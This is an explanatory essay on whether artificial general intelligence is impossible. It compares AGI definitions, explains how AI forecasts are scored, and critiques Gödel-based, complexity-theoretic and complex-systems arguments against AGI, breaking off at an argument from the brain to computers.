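# Is artificial general intelligence impossible? Hype and underestimation in forecasts of AI progress

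## What is being claimed, and how a forecast can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing, such as play chess. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Legg said in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025) that he meant it as the name of a field of study. But people soon began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine that nobody had defined.

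Some people believe that nobody can ever build artificial general intelligence, for instance because no mathematics could model a human mind closely enough. Others expect it, or something close to it, very soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

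A third view is that people should neither hype AI nor dismiss it. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind complain that people often do one or the other with today's tools, and they blame the lack of a clear way to measure general intelligence. Legg describes current systems as incredibly capable in some respects and quite fragile in others. This view is mostly about current systems, so it is compatible with almost any opinion about the future. Legg, for example, holds it and still expects AGI, in his modest sense of the term, within a few years.

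### What counts as AGI

The most widely used definition in surveys goes by another name, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

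An older definition under the same label is much weaker. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Readers easily confuse the two definitions. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, at one point attaches the older wording to a result from the Grace survey.

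The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave the panel a quantitative definition. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists then estimated the chance that more than half of them would one day agree that such a system exists, so in effect their vote settles the question. Even this definition is not fully consistent, because a footnote describes the target as beating "the top human performance", a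 higher bar than the 90th percentile.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He proposes a two-stage test. The agent first takes a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and one failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team with full access to the agent's internals gets a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task that it cannot do. If the team finds none, Legg would call the agent AGI for most practical purposes. "Full AGI" would also have to be capable of extraordinary feats, such as devising new theories in physics.

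The same machine can pass one of these definitions and fail another. Here are three invented systems.

| Hypothetical system | HLMI (Grace survey) | AGI (LEAP) | Minimal AGI (Legg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work, at three times their cost; cannot do physical work or learn a new card game | No | Yes | No |
| Matches an ordinary adult on every cognitive task, but never reaches the top tenth of any profession | No | No | Yes |
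| Does every job better and more cheaply than people, inside a laboratory that does not sell it | Yes | No | Yes |

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) writes the claim that a system A is an AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ the distribution from which the tasks are drawn, Π the measure of performance and B a budget of resources such as computing power and time. Majumdar argues that the claim is undefined rather than false until the speaker specifies all four. One way to score generality is average performance over the tasks. A stricter way is the highest level of performance that the system reaches on all but at most a chosen fraction δ of them.

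That notation shows how the three definitions differ. LEAP allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation (δ = 0.1) and up to five times the human cost. Legg's definition allows no failures and sets no cost limit, but requires only typical performance. HLMI also allows no failures, and it requires better-than-human performance at less than human cost.

Majumdar also objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because humans differ so much. The objection is fair when the term is used as a slogan, but a careful definition can answer it. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues used a well-educated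 adult as the standard and put GPT-5, a model from 2025, 57% of the way there.

Forecasters also date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

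### Four meanings of "impossible"

"AGI is impossible" can also mean several things. The strongest version is that AGI is **impossible in principle**, meaning that no computer, however large, could ever have general intelligence. To support this claim, an argument must show that logic, mathematics or physical law rules AGI out, however much money and time were available. Such an argument can be tested by checking its premises and steps. A single working AGI would refute the claim, but the failures of existing systems are hardly evidence for it, because the next system might still work.

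Someone who thinks AGI is **impossible in practice** might argue that building it would take more energy, data and money than anyone will ever have. Estimates of the resources needed are direct evidence for or against this claim. Legg points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre could draw 200 megawatts, ten million times as much. The comparison weakens the worry about energy, but leaves open whether anyone knows how to turn that much power into general intelligence.

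A narrower claim is that AGI is **impossible with present methods**, for example that feeding more text to bigger language models will never produce it. Evidence for or against this claim comes from whether particular weaknesses shrink as developers scale those methods up. Legg accepts a version of it. He said in December 2025 that learning new skills over an extended period, where AI systems were then weak, might need new algorithms and architectures as well as more data. In the same conversation he guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away. The two statements are consistent if researchers find the missing methods soon. Because methods change, the claim should specify which ones it covers and as of what date.

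Last, a speaker may only mean that AGI is **far off**, for example that it will not arrive before 2070. This claim accepts that AGI is possible and disputes the date. LEAP's median expert takes the same kind of position, expecting AGI around 2050 if it comes this century. The relevant evidence is measured rates of progress and the records of past forecasters.

A sound proof that AGI is impossible in principle would settle all four questions. But the mistakes of today's models are not an argument that AGI can never exist, and refuting the impossibility proofs would not show that AGI is near.

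### Hype, underestimation and reasonable misses

Hype means claiming more ability or faster progress than the evidence supports. Underestimation means claiming less ability or slower progress, and dismissal is its extreme form. Both are judged against the evidence the forecaster could have had when making the forecast, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a forecast was reasonable. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because it rains, and a gambler who bets everything on one number has not shown good judgment just because it comes up.

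In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines, reviewed his own predictions from 2025 and found that many had been too slow. One of the two main reasons he gives is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. By the definition above, that is a reasonable miss because the evidence was ambiguous.

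The other reason looks more like an error. Todd had not fully appreciated that steady progress on a logarithmic scale multiplies low scores. If a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) rises from 2% to 4%, a step of the same size on that scale takes a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He could have known this in 2025, and he says he had corrected the error by the end of that year.

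The same review shows how an overall verdict of "sceptic" or "enthusiast" can hide a forecaster's mistakes, because the same person can underestimate what AI will score on a test and overestimate what customers will pay for it. Todd expected slower progress than occurred on several benchmarks. He was about right to expect no large effects yet on economic output and employment. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

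### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as in "there is a 70% chance that an AI system passes this test by December". A single outcome can't prove the forecast wrong unless the stated probability is 0% or 100%, so judging the forecaster requires a collection of forecasts.

**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts of 70%, and seven of the events happen:

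observed frequency = events that happened ÷ forecasts made = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Ten forecasts can reveal only large calibration errors, because chance also affects the results. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, exactly seven will happen only 27% of the time, and between five and nine will happen 92% of the time.

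Calibration alone also sets a low standard. A forecaster who knows only that such events usually happen seven times in ten can say 70% every time, and be calibrated without having any idea which seven. The **Brier score** takes account of this by comparing each forecast with its own outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

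The **log score** uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, written qᵢ:

log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(qᵢ)

A lower score is better here too. For a forecast of 70%, qᵢ is 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it does not. The table below uses both formulas to score four forecasters on the same ten events, seven of which happen.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
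|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% every time | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 95% every time | 0.273 | 0.935 |
| 90% for the seven that happen, 20% for the three that do not | 0.019 | 0.141 |

The forecaster who says 95% is on the right side of 50% seven times out of ten but still scores worse than one who says 50%. Under both scores, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest where p = q.

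The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. If a forecaster gives a 99% probability to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely rises, because it cannot exceed 1, but the log score rises to 6.9. The log score has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens.

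Todd put a 7% chance on AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027, with the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, as the standard. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his forecast earns a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of 2.66, and he already calls it "woefully off". But someone who makes ten independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 7% has a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one come true. A critic would need to know how Todd's other low-probability forecasts turned out before calling him miscalibrated.

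The surprise is still some evidence against Todd's forecast. It favours a rival forecast of 50% over his by about seven to one. His own account of his reasoning is more informative than the score. He had overestimated the gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. Several misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence than a single miss, but weaker than they seem, because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. If progress speeds up, predictions about mathematics, coding and revenue can all turn out too low for the same reason.

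Forecasts of AGI itself cannot be scored yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some predictions will be hard to score even when their date arrives. The investor Nathan Benaich grades the previous year's predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report*. The last of the nine new predictions in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction comes with no definition of AGI, so it lacks resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. At the end of 2027, a grader who uses Legg's minimal AGI and one who uses HLMI could assess the same machine and mark the prediction differently.

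## Mathematical arguments that AGI cannot be built

A proof that AGI cannot be built would show that every forecast of its arrival date is too early. Three arguments might count as such a proof. One starts from a theorem in logic, another from the study of how much computing a problem requires, and the third from the mathematics of complex systems. The mathematics is well established, but each argument adds a premise about human beings to reach a conclusion about machines, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

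### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system F, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it would also prove the opposite of G, and so would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

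In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument that the mind is not a machine:

1. Suppose a machine could prove everything that a human mathematician can. Its output would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a sentence G that the machine cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

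Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains that one can repeat such extensions even beyond infinitely many steps without reaching a complete system. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards and conjectured that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce.

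The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning does not show that G is true. It shows that G is true if F is consistent:

Con(F) → G

Here Con(F) is the arithmetical statement that F is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional as well as the mathematician can. To do better, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent F cannot prove Con(F). Lucas therefore has to assume that people can know the consistency of the system that describes their own reasoning. But if people are machines, they cannot prove this consistency, so the assumption comes close to presupposing the conclusion.

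Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But the F in Lucas's argument would be a complete description of someone's mathematical thinking, which would probably be very long and which nobody has ever seen. People also make mistakes about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

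Penrose later made a more careful version of the argument. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), a paper sympathetic to this version, he concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by a "knowably sound" procedure. A sound procedure proves only true statements. Mathematicians could still be using a sound procedure that is too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. Penrose answered that the procedures available to mathematicians ought to be knowable. This is plausible for the steps they write down in a proof, but much less so for whatever happens in their brains when they find the proof or accept it as convincing.

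The procedure might also be unsound. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Alan Turing suggested that giving up consistency is the obvious way around Gödel's theorem. A machine that sometimes makes mistakes and later corrects them, as mathematicians do, is not the infallible theorem-prover of step 1. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) points out that part of a mathematician's work is choosing suitable assumptions, a fallible activity without exact rules, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from doing it fallibly too.

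Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. He thought either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He believed the first, but his theorem doesn't exclude the second. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey of this literature, found that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by Lucas or Penrose, although they disagree about where the arguments go wrong.

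Versions of the argument still appear. In January 2026, *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* used Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about infinite sequences of trees that some fairly strong axiom systems cannot prove. The paper argues that computers cannot construct the proof, and so arguably cannot understand it, though it grants that a computer could check a proof written in set theory. But a computer that can check proofs can also find them, if only by listing every possible text in order of length and checking each one. The obstacle would then be the absurdly long time this search takes, which Gödel's theorem does not address.

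*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the claim in Lucas's argument that machines have the blind spot. It contends that Con(F) is stronger than genuine consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to David Hilbert's. That sense concerns the derivations a system can actually produce. Whether or not logicians accept this notion of consistency, Lucas's argument fails even on the traditional one.

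The argument also does not show that AGI is impossible. If one machine cannot prove its Gödel sentence, another can, namely the first machine with that sentence added as an axiom. People will only ever prove finitely many theorems, and some machine could print all of them. So even if no single machine could match an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, it would not follow that machines must fail at any work that people actually do.

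### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that thinking is ordinary computation, which Penrose denied. It claims that making a human-like AI by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². If no such method exists, the problem is intractable. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

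The paper describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation encoded in n binary digits and b is something a human might do in it. The engineer's problem, called **AI-by-Learning**, is as follows.

*Given:* a number K and a way to draw samples from a distribution D.

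*Task:* find a program of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), computes an algorithm A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a human might show in situation s. If 3 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, an algorithm that picks at random succeeds 3% of the time, and A only has to beat that rate by ε. Both δ and ε may be small, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for some constant d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. The engineer may therefore fail on most attempts, and a successful attempt only has to produce an AI that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

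To prove that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, called **Perfect-vs-Chance**. It has nothing in particular to do with people. A distribution D produces pairs (x, y), where x has n binary digits and y has one, and the solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program M of size at most k always predicts y, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
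- **Chance:** for every program M of size at most k, Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to decide which case it is. In the chance case, programs can hardly do better than a coin toss. With γ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the most that any of them can gain over 50% is less than one part in 10³⁰. The cases could not be further apart, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. (Like most results of this kind, it depends on the unproved but widely held belief that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.)

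The proof of the "Ingenia theorem" then connects the two problems:

1. Suppose a fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and set K = k.
3. Run the learning method many times. Test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

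In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run has a non-negligible probability of finding one that beats chance. Even if that probability were only 1%, 500 runs would all fail less than 1% of the time. In the chance case no such program exists. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI made within the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it. They call today's impressive systems "decoys" whose errors careful tests will always expose. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported van Rooij as calling human-level AGI "impossible" because there will never be enough computing power. The paper itself accepts that AGI is possible in principle but argues that it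 is impossible in practice.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified a flaw in step 2 in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The letter D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the engineer's problem, but in the proof it stands for whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on those other distributions, and then step 3 would not work. The appendix of the original paper requires a method that succeeds "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof holds, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which is close to what computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

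Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Anyone predicting a chess player's next move can ignore the illegal ones, and natural images and sentences are also highly structured. Learning methods exploit this structure through their inductive biases, which make some patterns easier for them to learn than others. Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that type are intractable in general, even though many individual ones are easy.

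Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to train image-recognition systems, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no fast method can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. A defender might answer that ImageNet is a narrow task with images of limited size, while human cognition is open-ended. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. Sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, is trivial to learn at any image size, but the proof would imply that this is intractable too.

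According to the defence that Guerzhoy reports, partly from a social media post by van Rooij, the proof covers only "polytime-sampleable" distributions, from which a reasonably fast program could generate samples. Many of these still have no connection with people. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples, although a computer can generate as many examples as one likes.

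One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can also compute such functions with pen and paper, so some human behaviour would be unlearnable from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and adds that the task may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. An AI could also follow the written instructions, as a person would, instead of guessing the result from examples.

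A further difficulty is the paper's low standard for success, which Van Rooij and colleagues say existing AI systems fail to meet. But any current chatbot gives replies that a person might have given far more often than chance, which is close to zero because almost no random string of letters is a sensible reply to a question. The theorem concerns how the required resources grow as situations become more complex, so it could be true even though systems do well on the situations people actually meet. But then it would not show that those systems are far from human-like.

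*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the Ingenia theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) has since added an objection from evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce a creature with human-level language, then human evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. This objection counts against the Ingenia paper's broad claim that making human-like minds is intractable by any method. It has less force against the narrower claim about learning from recorded behaviour, because evolution did not produce humans that way.

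Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this shows that human behaviour *is* learnable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They could have made that point without their theorem, since companies that call AGI inevitable have never offered a proof.

### Complex systems and the limits of data

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate and defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. In outline, it goes like this:

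1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that adequately predicts a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognition in software, which would require such a model.
4. So AGI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and has no fixed set of possible states, and whose parts interact and depend on context. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. Computers can only run models, they argue, so faster computers don't help where no adequate model exists.

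The formal part of the argument concerns **ergodicity**. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the averages differ. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5% per round:

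½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going will get about as many heads as tails, so the long-run growth factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% per round. For players who start with $100, the two averages separate quickly:

| Rounds played | Average over all possible players | Player with equal heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
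| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very rich players keep the average high. Someone who expected to get the average would almost certainly end up with less.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning as follows. A developer trains a model by minimising its average error on a sample of data:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

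Here f is the model, f(xᵢ) is its output for example i, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ measures the error. A low R̂ reliably indicates low error in use only if the training data and the data met in use come from the same distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that no past data represent, so no training set can ever be adequate.

The premise about shifting data is reasonable, and engineers know the problem well, but the conclusion is much stronger. Learning theory does not guarantee success when the distribution changes, but this does not mean that learning must fail. Nor does non-ergodicity imply unpredictability. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet the simple calculation above describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this does not show that real complex systems are equally easy to model. That is fair, but it means that the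 difficulty must come from something other than non-ergodicity.

Another simple example shows how a learner can handle a non-ergodic process. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The average over many such experiments is 50% heads, but the share of heads in any single experiment settles at either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. A predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance does badly, but one that learns from the first twenty tosses can identify the coin almost for certain and predict well from then on.

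Trained neural networks can adapt in a similar way. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which such networks came close to the best possible predictions, even for sources whose statistics occasionally change abruptly. It also reports limits that partly support Landgrebe and Smith. The networks perform worse when a new source is unlike the kinds they were trained on, and a system that has to act needs more than prediction. How well machines handle truly unfamiliar changes must therefore be determined by experiment rather than by the mathematics of ergodicity.

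### Does intelligence need a perfect model?

The philosopher and AI researcher William Rapaport objects mainly to steps 2 and 3. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) points out that the claim that mathematicians "cannot" model complex systems might mean either that nobody currently knows how or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence supports the first. In their book, they often refer to "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. When they consider whether mathematicians might invent something better, they answer that leading scientists, such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought it impossible. The book contains no proof about complex systems comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

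Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively. This makes step 2 more or less true by definition, but it is then no longer obvious that human thinking, as opposed to the living brain, is a complex system in that sense.

His main reply is that a perfect model may be unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. But people are not perfect drivers, and the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Similarly, AGI has to perform somewhere within the wide range of human ability, and does not have to reproduce any particular person's brain. Engineers already build things that work in complex surroundings without exact models of them. Aircraft fly, for example, even though nobody can calculate the turbulence around them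 exactly. A model can also treat what it cannot calculate as random. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* gives a theoretical account of how machine learning models use probability to handle complexity.

Humans are the best example of success with imperfect models. A person's past experience, like a training set, does not contain the future, and nobody has a complete model of the world. Rapaport argues that thinking requires leaving things out, because a mind that attended to everything could never act. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to new situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But they are materialists who claim no non-physical power for the brain, so they need to explain why people can manage with partial models and machines cannot.

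Their answer is that the brain works as a whole and that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed to reproduce it, even if physics allows a simulation in principle. That may well be true, but it matters for AGI only if copying a brain is the only way to build AGI, which is step 3 again. There is also a tension in their account of the claim, because they call AGI "mathematically impossible" but describe their position as being about what people can obtain in practice.

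### Abilities that the argument would rule out

If an argument implies that machines cannot do something they already do, at least one of its premises is false. Conversation is a good test, because Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Their book, as quoted by Rapaport, says it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared in the same year as the book, and Rapaport suggested in 2023 that it arguably did give such responses. It is doubtful that it did so in every conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith could point to long exchanges in which chatbots lose track of the conversation. But their argument gave no reason to expect chatbots to converse as well as they do.

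In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claim more specifically that machines will fail when they meet sequences of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) that were not in their training data. This is hard to believe even of ordinary use, since most long messages that people type are sequences nobody has written before. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes a clearer case from mathematics, in which several AI systems disproved a conjecture from 1946, one of them by a different proof from the first. No training text contained a disproof before the first system found one.

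Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", which follow explicit rules, and they could reply that mathematics is one of the latter. The disproofs refute the claim about new sequences of tokens, but they don't show that a machine could run a hospital ward or bring up a child. Landgrebe and Smith could limit their broad argument to open-ended activities like these, but they would then need a way to identify in advance which activities machines can't master. So far, critics can recognise a "logic system" most easily after a machine has mastered it.

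Landgrebe and Smith's older formulation has a similar weakness. They wrote in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that language models "merely compute the most likely symbol output sequence". This roughly describes how a model produces text, but by itself it doesn't limit what the text can achieve, since the most likely continuation of a correct half-finished proof may well be the rest of the proof.

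### The critique of benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also attack their opponents' most commonly cited evidence, rising benchmark scores. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. The best systems scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign of contamination, meaning that the answers had been in the training data.

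Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less capable. The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect broken tests, so it is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that is not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while similar models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking but caution that the new tasks are longer and harder by design. The gap therefore reflects both contamination and difficulty, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

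Some commercial models could guess wrong answer options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such contamination reliably in all settings. Language models that grade other models' answers tend to favour long ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. These problems fit Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

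The critique gives good reason to distrust a high score as proof of general ability, especially on an old public test, but it does not show that the ability is missing. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, writing that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence without providing evidence that it is impossible, and that models continue to make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. They also predict that constantly renewed tests with unseen material will show that machines cannot become intelligent. This prediction is useful because results on such tests can count against it, although Landgrebe and Smith attach no date or score to it.

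### What each argument would prove

The arguments differ a good deal in how much they would rule out if their premises were true.

| Argument | What it would prove if sound | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose, from Gödel's theorem | No ordinary computer can match everything that an idealised human mathematician could come to know | Computers that do all the work people actually do; machines that use physical processes beyond ordinary computation |
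| Ingenia theorem | No feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples as situations grow more complex | AGI in principle; success in situations of limited complexity |
| Landgrebe and Smith, from complex systems | Nobody can obtain a model good enough to give a machine human-level intelligence | Very capable systems for particular tasks, including most of mathematics |

Arguments about understanding or consciousness do not by themselves limit what machines can do. In John Searle's Chinese Room, for example, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand, and Searle assumes that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

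## Does it follow that AGI is possible, or that nothing is impossible?

The failure of three arguments that AGI is impossible doesn't show that it is possible, because there may be a sound one that nobody has found. Showing that AGI is possible takes a separate argument, and the usual one starts from the human brain, which already has general intelligence. This argument has a strong version about computers and a weaker one about physical things in general.

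### From brains to computers

The strong version has four steps:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system, and it has general intelligence.
2. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
3. So some program would make a computer behave as a human brain does.
4. So no law of nature forbids a computer with general intelligence.

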